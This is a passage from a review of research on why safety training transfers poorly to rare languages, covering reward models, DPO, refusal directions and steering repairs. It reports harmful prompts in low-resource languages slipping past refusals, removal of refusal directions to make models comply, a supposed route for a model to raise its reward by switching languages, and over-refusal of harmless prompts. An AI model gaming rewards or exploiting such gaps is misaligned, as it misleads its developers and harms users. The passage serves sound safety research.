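Suppose the SFT model refuses the pensioner request 20% of the time, so the odds of refusal are 0.25. With β = 1 and a reward gap of 2 in favour of refusal, the odds become 0.25 × e² ≈ 1.85, a refusal rate of 65%. The table shows the results for other gaps and for a weaker penalty.

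| Reward gap in favour of refusal | Refusal rate with β = 1 | Refusal rate with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 93% |
| 1 | 40% | 65% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| −1 | 8% | 3% |

If a reward model gives a Yoruba refusal and a Yoruba fraud letter the same score, the refusal rate stays at 20% whatever the value of β, so weakening the penalty won't help.

The refusal rate after training also depends on the rate before it. With a gap of 2 and β = 1, a model that refuses one Yoruba request in a thousand would still refuse only about seven in a thousand after training. In practice the rate might rise less, because the algorithm learns from answers the model writes, and few of those would be refusals. This is one reason developers usually run SFT first.

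### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the second method in the Hausa study, uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. If a model's probabilities are the best response to some reward, that reward must equal β · log(π / π_ref), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The extra term cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the ranking loss becomes:

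L = −log σ(β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the other one. In the pensioner example, training raised the probability of the refusal from 20% to 65% and lowered that of the letter from 80% to 35%. With β = 1, the implied gap is log(65/20) − log(35/80), or about 2, which matches the reward gap that produced those probabilities. The loss has fallen to 0.13, from 0.69 at the start of training, when the implied gap was 0.

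The choice of method affects where transfer to a rare language can fail. If a developer trains a reward model on English pairs and then runs reinforcement learning on Yoruba prompts, the reward model must score Yoruba answers. DPO on English pairs uses no Yoruba text, so, like English SFT, it changes Yoruba answers only through parameters the languages share. Unlike SFT, it also trains the model away from the harmful answer.

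Both methods need preference pairs, and Lemofouet and colleagues name the shortage of native-language preference data as one cause of weak safety in rare languages. Reward-gap optimization, one of the proposed repairs, is among the methods that don't need pairs in each language. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers labelled good or bad. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Lim and colleagues (2025) reduced toxicity by 99% in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English, by combining KTO with SFT. This result may not apply to Yoruba, because Singlish shares so much with English.

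### A reward model that was guessing

To test RLHF in rare languages, Shen and colleagues translated their preference pairs into the five common and five rare languages they had used for SFT. They trained one reward model on all ten languages, starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They then used the reward model to train the ten-language SFT version of Llama 2 for 1,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

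The reward model picked the better answer in 63.3% of pairs in common languages and 49.4% in rare ones. Guessing would give 50% in both. Adding training examples designed to strengthen the model raised the figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%.

The formula for two answers gives a rough estimate of such a reward model's effect. Suppose its scores for the two answers always differ by 2 points, and it favours refusal for 63.3% of harmful prompts. If the language model can't distinguish the prompts that the reward model gets wrong, it responds to the average gap, which is 2 × (0.633 − 0.367), or about 0.53. With β = 1, a refusal rate of 20% would then rise to about 30%. With an accuracy of 49.4%, the average gap is almost zero and the rate stays at about 20%. So reinforcement learning should have helped a little in common languages and made no difference in rare ones.

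Instead, the harmful rate rose in both groups. The table's last three columns use the same arithmetic as the earlier tables for GPT-4 and Llama 2.

| Languages | Version | Harmful rate | Harmful answers per 100 prompts | Refusals per 100 prompts | Irrelevant answers per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | SFT only | 57.4% | 22 | 16 | 62 |
| Common | SFT, then RL | 66.0% | 22 | 12 | 66 |
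| Rare | SFT only | 70.6% | 20 | 8 | 72 |
| Rare | SFT, then RL | 78.0% | 18 | 5 | 76 |

The weak reward model, which Shen and colleagues blame, can't fully explain the rise in the harmful rate. The rate rose by 8.6 points in common languages, where the reward model was better than chance, and by 7.4 in rare ones, where it was no better than chance. The number of harmful answers hardly changed, but the model refused less often and gave more irrelevant answers, which suggests that the training run damaged the model more generally. In Hausa, the share of on-topic answers fell from 32% to 10%, so the harmful rate for Hausa is based on only a tenth of the prompts.

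Reinforcement learning on English alone didn't help either. The harmful rate in English was 60%, compared with 43% after English-only SFT. The average in rare languages was 79.2%, almost the same as after English-only SFT.

Like the SFT results, the reward model's low accuracy in rare languages could come from too little pre-training text, as Shen and colleagues argue, or from poor machine translation. Gureja and colleagues found that reward models were 1–3 points more accurate on test pairs translated by Google Translate than on pairs translated by an NLLB model. They tested more widely written languages, and the effect could be much larger in Kamba.

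This small experiment shows that equal numbers of translated pairs don't guarantee an equally good reward model in every language. It can't show that today's reward models also guess in Igbo, or that RLHF can't work in that language. Meta's chat version of Llama 2, which had also been through RLHF, was far less harmful in both groups of languages than either version Shen and colleagues trained. Better safety training therefore made a large difference without a new base model, although the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

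### Reward models and AI judges in more languages

Gureja and colleagues tested a wider range of reward models on about 2,870 preference pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, which they translated into 23 languages. Some were classifiers trained with the ranking loss. Others were models trained with DPO, whose probabilities can serve as scores. The third type, often called an AI judge, was a general language model prompted to choose the better answer.

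AI judges scored 3% lower on average than in English, while the other two types scored more than 8% lower. The table gives accuracy in four languages, and guessing would again score 50%.

| Model | Type | Average | Portuguese | Hindi | Persian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | AI judge | 83.5% | 83.9% | 83.2% | 81.9% | 82.4% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | 76.2% | 79.4% | 72.9% | 74.2% | 64.0% |
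| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Classifier | 70.5% | 75.5% | 60.9% | 64.4% | 70.3% |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | DPO | 68.1% | 73.4% | 59.4% | 57.5% | 59.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo was almost equally accurate in all four languages, so a large general model can avoid most of the drop. The Tülu model's accuracy in Persian was within 8 points of chance, even though Persian has far more text online than Igbo. On the safety pairs, the ten best models lost about 6 points on average. BTRM Qwen 2 lost 11.7 points, while Llama 3 70B gained 2.9.

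Hindi, Hebrew and Persian belong to the middle group by share of Common Crawl, and none of the languages tested is as rare as Kamba or Igbo. *Lost in Translation: Do LVLM Judges Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which tests judges that handle both images and text, added Bengali and Kazakh for this reason. *mR3* (2025), which trains reward models to reason before they score, describes research on multilingual reward models as highly limited. It is also unclear how much these accuracies matter in practice. Gureja and colleagues note that even in English, a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce a better language model.

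A reward model can rank answers well in every language and still give the same answer a higher score in some languages than in others. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four reward models and four AI judges the same prompts and answers in 23 languages, including English. The judges' average scores differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale of 1 to 5. Scores tended to be high for Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic, and low for English, French, Italian and Spanish. The reward models tended to give higher scores in languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl (rank correlation −0.81).

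A reward model's scores can shift between languages even when it still ranks most answers correctly. This matters wherever developers use a fixed pass mark, for instance to filter out unsafe answers. One reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, ranked 93% of safety pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but with the same pass mark it accepted 23% of answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. One poor answer to a loaded question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. Newer judges also accepted safety answers at different rates across languages, with a largest difference of 19.6 percentage points for GPT-4.1-mini and 32.7 for Qwen3-32B.

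Zhou and colleagues found that evaluators tended to give higher scores when they were less certain, but this didn't fully explain the differences between languages. Translation may also have contributed. Zhou and colleagues describe the test set as professionally translated by people, whereas Gureja and colleagues say they translated it with Google Translate and had people check the results.

Scoring one language higher doesn't necessarily distort reinforcement learning. If a reward model adds 3 points to every Yoruba answer, the gap between a Yoruba refusal and a Yoruba fraud letter stays the same, and so does the best policy. But a model with mostly English safety training may answer a Yoruba request with a refusal in English. Suppose the reward model scores a refusal 2 points above the letter when both are in the same language. With the extra 3 points for Yoruba, the Yoruba letter scores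 1 point above the English refusal. If those were the only two possible answers and β = 1, reinforcement learning would lower the refusal rate from 20% to 8%.

These numbers are invented. The comparisons by Zhou and colleagues don't measure this effect directly, because they keep the prompt and answer in the same language, but they do suggest that a model could learn to get higher rewards by switching languages.

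### Less toxic text after training in English

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) provide the best evidence that English preference training can work in other languages. They used DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same prompt. They then tested the models in 17 languages, using about 1,000 prompts per language chosen to draw out insults, threats or obscenity. For each prompt, they collected 25 short continuations and checked whether an automatic classifier rated any of them toxic.

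| Model | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation, before | After English DPO |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2, 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23, 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The rate more than halved in every model, without any training examples in the other 16 languages. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained only a small set of added parameters in them. The text became somewhat less fluent, and the larger models' continuations became less varied.

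Li and colleagues also examined mGPT's neurons to see why the training transferred. Each neuron responds to certain patterns in the text and makes certain next tokens more likely. Of the model's 196,608 neurons, they found 36 that promoted toxic words and were active on prompts that led to toxic text. Some of these promoted related words in several languages at once. Reducing the activity of all 36 by hand cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on the classifier's scale of 0 to 1. English DPO also reduced these neurons' activity in every language.

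One would expect this if the languages share a representation of toxic content. Toxicity also fell more in languages that shared more with English. When Li and colleagues ran the retrieval test for shared meaning on mGPT, accuracy correlated with the reduction in toxicity across languages at 0.73. Of the languages tested, Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least and had the least text in mGPT's pre-training data. Li and colleagues couldn't test whether the benefit shrinks further or disappears in Yoruba, because their toxicity classifier didn't support rare languages.

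*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) found that preference training also improved answers in languages missing from the preference data. According to Gureja and colleagues, the team trained Aya-23-8B using user conversations translated into 23 languages. The gains were in the general quality of chat answers, so they are better evidence that preference training as a whole transfers across languages than that refusal does. Results on other tasks are mixed. Li and colleagues cite one study in which English reward models improved summaries in other languages, and another in which preference training mostly in English worsened answers to questions in other languages.

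### Learning to refuse again in twelve European languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested refusal more directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They created RefusEU, a set of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They then used DPO to train refusal back into versions of Llama 3.1 in which others had disabled it. The table shows the average attack success rate, here the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. The six common languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The other six are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

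| Training data | Pairs | 8B, six common | 8B, other six | 70B, six common | 70B, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, refusal disabled | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six common languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
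| Meta's original model | – | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

Training on fewer than 3,000 English pairs made the 8B model much safer than Meta's original version in the six less-resourced languages. But the 70B model still had an attack success rate of 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, and its average across the less-resourced group was twice that of Meta's original.

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training isn't enough and that balanced data worked best for both model sizes. Their results support this only for the 70B model. For the 8B model, balanced data gave the highest (worst) average rate of the four training sets, and English-only training did better with a twelfth as many pairs.

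English-only training made the smaller model safer, but the share of its answers in the same language as the prompt fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal counts as safe, but it may be useless to someone who wrote in Slovak. The 70B model kept answering in the language of the prompt, which may explain why it was less safe after English-only training, if both models refuse more readily in English. Because every preferred answer in the training data was a refusal, the models may also have become too ready to refuse ordinary requests, which attack success rates don't measure.

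The researchers also trained the 8B model on each language separately and report that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Spanish and Portuguese. But training on English reduced the attack success rate more than training on the related language in all four directions. Training on Czech brought the rate in Polish down to 3.9%, while training on English brought it down to 2.0%. Even in Latvian, the rate was lower after training on English (6.2%) than after training on Latvian (8.1%). Training on Latvian left the rate at 35.0% in English and 33.0% in Polish.

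So for this model, the strength of the training language seems to matter more than its relation to the language of the prompt. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for refusal directions, which are the average differences between a model's hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. It finds, across languages including Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, that directions from languages in which a model is already fairly safe work broadly in others, but directions from languages in which it is very unsafe don't reliably work anywhere.

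### Whether toxicity and refusal transfer alike

The table compares what each team tried to change and which languages it tested.

| Study | Behaviour trained | Training languages | Languages tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Refusal | Ten | The same ten, including Hausa, Igbo and Kamba | RL raised the harmful rate above that of SFT alone |
| Li and colleagues | Less toxic text | English | 17, none of them rare | Toxicity more than halved in every model |
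| Dang and colleagues | Better chat answers | Up to 23 | 23, none of them rare | Gains in languages left out of training |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | Refusal | One to 12 | 12 European | Large gains from English alone, less even in the 70B model |

The less-resourced group in RefusEU includes Polish, which makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl. Even Latvian and Slovenian, which are official languages of the European Union, have far more written text than Kamba. This leaves only one study in the table with results for languages such as Igbo and Kamba, and it used the weakest reward model.

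Reductions in toxicity are likely to transfer across languages more easily than refusal. A toxic prompt usually contains an insult or threat that the model can detect directly, and training only has to make similar words less likely. The pensioner request contains no offensive words, so to refuse it, the model has to recognize that the letter is meant to deceive someone and then give a different kind of answer.

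Two studies of Llama 2 offer some support for this. Both trained its 7-billion-parameter base version on English preference data. Li and colleagues cut toxicity by more than half across 17 languages, while Shen and colleagues' RL only lowered the rate of harmful responses from 70–79% to 67–74% in Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. The teams used different training methods and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between the two behaviours. But both tested widely written languages, so a shortage of pre-training text is a less likely explanation for the different results.

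In the RefusEU models, refusal transferred about as well as lower toxicity in relative terms. On the two multilingual toxicity tests that Krasnodębska and colleagues ran, the rate of harmful answers fell by at least three quarters, from about 20% to below 5%, with every training set. After English-only training, the 70B model's attack success rate on RefusEU fell by a similar proportion in Slovenian, from 73.3% to 19.8%, and by more than that on average across the less-resourced group.

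Refusal may have transferred so much better in the RefusEU models than in Llama 2 because of their earlier safety training. Meta had already safety-trained them before others disabled their refusals, so English DPO may have restored a behaviour that was still partly present, and done so in several languages at once. Researchers could separate the effect of this history from that of a better pre-trained model by running English-only refusal training on the base version of Llama 3.1 and testing it in Igbo and Kamba as well as Slovenian.

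## Whether models recognise harm they fail to refuse

A safety-trained model that complies with a harmful request in Amharic may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it but not refused. In this debate, "recognise" means only that a simple calculation on the model's hidden states can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues examined the internals of three models and concluded that the information about harm is usually present but often fails to produce a refusal. Other teams have found that this information gets weaker or disappears in some rare languages.

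### The harmfulness direction

To set up that calculation, researchers run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones. They record the hidden state at the end of each prompt, at one chosen layer, and average each set. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The harmfulness score of a prompt x measures how far its hidden state h(x) lies along that direction:

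s(x) = h(x) · v

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose harmful English prompts average (4.8, 6.4) and harmless ones average (2.4, 3.2). The difference is (2.4, 3.2), and dividing it by its length, 4, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful English prompt scores 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.8 × 6.4 = 8 along this direction, and the average harmless one scores 4. If harmful Yoruba prompts average (3, 4), their average score is 5, which is closer to the harmless English score than to the harmful one.

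Terminology varies between papers. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compute almost the same difference, but restrict the harmful prompts to those the model tends to refuse. They call the result a refusal direction.

### Three models in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on PolyRefuse, a set of translated prompts. Wang and colleagues had created it in 14 languages, and Aziz and colleagues extended it to 23. Each language has 572 harmful test prompts and 500 harmless ones. The table shows how often the models refused harmful prompts, with the refusal rate for harmless prompts in brackets.

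| Languages | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten common, average | 85.6% (0.9%) | 94.5% (1.7%) | 83.5% (0.6%) |
| Seven in the middle group, average | 74.4% (2.5%) | 92.5% (1.6%) | 69.8% (1.1%) |
| **Six rare, average** | **28.8% (13.5%)** | **70.3% (10.1%)** | **32.5% (5.9%)** |
| Swahili | 22.9% (9.0%) | 86.2% (1.0%) | 38.6% (0.8%) |
| Amharic | 4.4% (5.4%) | 72.7% (14.4%) | 9.8% (7.0%) |
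| Burmese | 29.5% (8.4%) | 54.9% (3.8%) | 40.2% (8.0%) |
| Khmer | 31.1% (7.0%) | 74.3% (5.4%) | 44.8% (5.2%) |
| Sinhala | 41.4% (11.6%) | 67.0% (5.8%) | 40.9% (4.8%) |
| Yoruba | 43.5% (39.8%) | 66.6% (30.4%) | 20.8% (9.8%) |

On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in common languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in rare ones. Qwen2.5's refusals in Amharic and Yoruba were almost unrelated to whether the prompt was harmful. In Amharic, it refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones.

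A GPT-4o mini grader labelled the answers. On a sample of 600, its labels matched human ones 92.5% of the time, and most of its errors were false refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower. The grader was also told to count garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals. This makes the Amharic figures hard to interpret, because native speakers who read Qwen2.5's Amharic answers for *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reported that the script was severely corrupted. Many of the 95.6% of harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 didn't refuse in Amharic may have produced nonsense instead of help.

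Aziz and colleagues then computed one harmfulness direction for each model from all ten common languages combined and used it to score prompts in the other 13. They measured separation with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Most languages scored above 0.85, and even the weakest results in rare languages were well above 0.5. Some of these high values came from languages in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful prompts.

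The scores were lower overall in rare languages, however. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless English prompts follow bell curves centred on 8 and 4, each with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. A model that refuses any prompt scoring above 6 will refuse 98% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones. If harmful prompts in Yoruba average 5 and harmless ones 1, with the same spread, the model will refuse only 16% of the harmful prompts, although the two groups are as far apart as in English. Lowering the threshold to 3 for Yoruba would restore the English refusal rates.

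This example has an AUC of 0.998, well above 0.85. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts form bell curves with equal spreads and the AUC is 0.85, setting the refusal threshold halfway between them would block about 77% of harmful prompts and 23% of harmless ones. An AUC of 0.85 is therefore clear evidence that the hidden states contain information about harm, but a product that refused almost a quarter of ordinary requests would be of little use.

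A score might also separate prompts without affecting what the model does. To check, Aziz and colleagues changed the hidden states as the models ran. When they removed the direction, refusal of harmful prompts in common languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen2.5 and below 15% in the other two models. When they added more of it, refusal recovered in many of the rare languages, though they needed a larger amount than common languages did.

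These tests show that the mechanism that produces refusals still works in rare languages if it gets a strong enough signal. They don't show that the model's own signal in Yoruba represents harm, because earlier work in English found that adding such a direction makes a model refuse harmless prompts too. The claim that the model represents harm therefore depends on the separation of the scores, which in turn depends on the prompts used to measure it.

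### A repair that needs 64 examples

If the main problem is a misplaced threshold, a few examples in each language should help a lot. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that reads the hidden state once per prompt, using ten directions drawn from the common languages instead of one. They set its threshold using the common-language examples plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. Without changing the model's parameters, the system adds the harmfulness direction to the hidden state when the classifier labels a prompt harmful and removes it when the label is harmless.

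The table shows selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, averaged over the six rare languages. A model that refuses everything scores 0. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier methods that also steer a model by changing its hidden states, here adapted to use the same examples.

| Method | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
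| New method, common-language examples only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| New method, with 32 rare-language examples per class | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| CAST, same examples | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, same examples | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |

The method scores 54.5 points against 33.6 and 6.8 for the two baselines, but this comparison makes it look better than it is, because the models score 34.0 without any intervention. The adapted version of AdaSteer, which scores 6.8, is also a weak baseline, since AdaSteer averages about 29 points with the data its own developers released. The method's gain over no intervention is 20.5 points, which is still large for so few examples. Refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, about halfway to the rate in common languages, while refusal of harmless prompts rose from 9.9% to 12.7%.

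For Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, most of the gain came before the researchers added any rare-language examples. Llama 3.1 got worse without them, which fits the idea that its scores are on a different scale in rare languages. In Gemma 2, a classifier calibrated on one rare language worked about as well in the other five. Calibration transferred much less well in Llama 3.1, so a developer can't assume that 64 Khmer prompts will help in Sinhala.

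The intervention didn't lower scores on a general knowledge test in the four rare languages where the test was available, and it slowed the models by at most about 2%. It also raised refusal rates on prompts that native speakers had written or edited in five varieties of Indonesian and related languages, from 6–16% to 60–89%. But the researchers measured these rates only on harmful prompts, and adding the direction to every prompt without consulting the classifier gave rates 2 to 4 points higher. The test therefore gives little evidence of whether the system can tell which Indonesian requests should be refused.

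The remaining failures differ between models. In Gemma 2, the classifier had labelled 94% of the harmful prompts that still went unrefused as harmless. In Qwen2.5, it had labelled 68% of such prompts as harmful, so the system added the direction, but the model still didn't refuse. The most extreme case was Amharic, where the classifier caught 84% of harmful prompts but Qwen2.5 refused only 32%. Since garbled text counts as a non-refusal, this may partly be due to Qwen2.5 failing to write Amharic, which adjusting a threshold would not fix. The ability to write the language is the last of the four conditions for safety training to carry over.

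### A direction that languages share

All of this assumes that a direction computed in one language represents the same thing in another. Wang and colleagues provide the main evidence that it does, at least where safety training already works. They computed refusal directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai prompts and tested them in 14 languages. Removing any one of these directions made the models comply with most harmful prompts in nearly every language, while adding one cut compliance to nearly zero in most languages. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel.

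Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, found a similar result for individual neurons instead of directions. They identified the neurons that respond more strongly to harmful prompts in all six languages they tested, which made up 0.12% of the neurons they examined in Qwen3 8B. Switching these off raised the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer from 16% to 69%, while switching off the same number of random neurons raised it only to about 18%. The rarest of the six languages was Bengali, so the result isn't evidence about rarer languages such as Amharic or Yoruba.

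Yoruba was the exception in PolyRefuse. The models complied with 57–83% of harmful Yoruba prompts, and adding the English refusal direction to Gemma 2 only lowered its rate from 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues explain such failures by arguing that the direction is the same in every language, but that harmful and harmless prompts lie closer together along it outside English, and the harmful prompts that get answered tend to lie between the two groups. Aziz and colleagues, who also attribute this view to Verma and Bharadwaj (2025), consider it incomplete.

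Wang and colleagues' measurements of overlap between harmful and harmless prompts don't explain the results for Yoruba very well. They use the silhouette score, which rises as the two groups become tighter and further apart. In Llama 3.1, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Harmful and harmless prompts were therefore easier to tell apart in Yoruba than in German, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same reversal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba prompts form compact groups that are still poorly separated. If so, the score can't show that overlap causes the failures. In Gemma 2, however, Yoruba had the lowest score of the five languages reported.

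*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* gives better support for overlap. It tests a larger version, Qwen2.5 14B, in which the separation decreases roughly as safety does.

| Language | Compliance with harmful prompts | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

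Adding the English direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at the layer where the English direction works best, but matched it more closely several layers later. Looking at a single layer may therefore miss a language's signal that appears elsewhere in the model. Machine translation may account for some of the results, especially in Bashkir, where the prompts were checked without native speakers.

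### How little signal is enough

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* presents what looks like the strongest evidence against Aziz and colleagues. Its prompt set, LoDNA, covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English questions, then wrote a second version of each that fits local life. The paper reports how much of the English refusal signal each language keeps:

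signal kept = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

Each r is the average hidden state for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones, without the scaling to length 1. With scores measured along the English direction, the formula reduces to a ratio:

signal kept = (gap between average harmful and harmless scores in the language) / (the same gap in English)

The table gives the results for the corrected translations. The localized versions gave similar ones.

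| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the 12 figures are below 10%. This can be consistent with an AUC above 0.85, because the signal kept depends only on the gap between the averages, while AUC also depends on the spread around them. The next table extends the invented example, with the English threshold still at 6.

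| Case | Average harmful and harmless scores | Spread | Signal kept | AUC | Harmful prompts refused at 6 | Harmful and harmless refused at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8 and 4 | 1 | 100% | 0.998 | 98% | 98% and 2% |
| Yoruba, scores shifted down | 5 and 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.998 | 16% | 98% and 2% |
| Yoruba, small gap and small spread | 5.2 and 4.8 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.998 | 0% | 98% and 2% |
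| Yoruba, small gap and large spread | 5.2 and 4.8 | 1 | 10% | 0.61 | 21% | 58% and 42% |

When a language keeps only a tenth of the signal, harmful prompts can still be separated from harmless ones almost perfectly if the scores within each group are very similar. If the scores vary as much as they do in English, a tenth of the signal is nearly useless. A low figure for the signal kept therefore shows that the English threshold will fail, but not whether a new threshold would work.

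The negative figures are harder to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who found AUCs well above 0.5 in Amharic and Swahili using models from the same Llama and Qwen2.5 families. A negative figure means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones, which would put the AUC along that direction below 0.5 if the spreads are similar.

Differences in method could produce this conflict. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages to compute their direction and chose the best layer for each model, while the LoDNA table uses English alone and layer 16 throughout. The Bashkir result shows how misleading a fixed layer can be. The LoDNA paper also has no comparison language besides English. It says that no suitable language exists for models of this size, but Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused about 90% of harmful prompts in both Polish and Thai. If Polish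 or Thai also kept only 10% of the English signal, the low figures for Hausa and Twi would be much weaker evidence that models fail to recognise harm in those languages.

The paper also claims that the models fail to refuse in over 98.8% of cases, which doesn't fit the rest of the evidence. It bases this on an estimate that they begin a standard refusal only about 1% of the time. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 refused 39% of harmful Swahili prompts and Qwen2.5 refused 23%. The 1% figure is the probability of particular stock phrases, so it misses refusals in other words or in an unexpected language.

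Even LoDNA partly favours the explanation that models recognise harm but fail to act on it. It describes a case in which Mistral complied with a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, and concludes that the model understood the request but didn't route it to refusal. However, it calls its evidence correlational and warns that splitting Amharic words into many fragments may distort the hidden states before any safety mechanism could act on them.

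### Harmless prompts that look harmful

PolyRefuse's harmless prompts are ordinary instructions that have little in common with its harmful ones, so a score might separate the two sets by topic, vocabulary or length without detecting harm. A harder test would be to separate the pensioner request from a request for a letter warning about the same fraud.

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) tested this directly by training a classifier on the hidden states of English prompts and applying it to nine other languages. The harmless prompts were again ordinary instructions in the easy condition, and came from XSTest in the hard one. XSTest is a collection built to catch models that refuse harmless requests because they contain alarming words. The table shows AUC for Qwen2.5 7B and, in the last column, for Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model.

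| Language | Qwen2.5, easy | Qwen2.5, hard | Aya Expanse, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The easy results agree with those of Aziz and colleagues. The hard results show that much of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts in rare languages came from features that merely accompany harm. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the best threshold for Swahili in Qwen2.5 would refuse about 71% of harmful prompts and 29% of harmless ones. The figures for Amharic would be 54% and 46%, which is barely better than chance.

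Poor translation is an obvious alternative explanation, because Balani and Panda used a small NLLB model. They translated the hard prompts back into English and measured how many character sequences matched the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese had almost the same translation score, but AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.02 in Vietnamese. This makes translation less likely to be the whole explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a hard prompt often depends on one word, and a translation can get that word wrong while matching nearly every other character. The two conditions also used different harmful prompts, so resemblance wasn't the only thing that changed.

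Fragmentation into tokens accounted for about half of the link between a language's rarity and its drop in AUC, but nine languages were too few to separate the effect of fragmentation from that of rarity. Qwen2.5 splits Hindi about as finely as Amharic but lost far less accuracy on it, which is evidence against fragmentation as the main cause.

The hard prompts also cast doubt on part of the repair. Aziz and colleagues report that the repaired model refuses 12.7% of harmless prompts, but those were easy ones. It might refuse much more often when a user asks in Swahili how to protect a relative from fraud.

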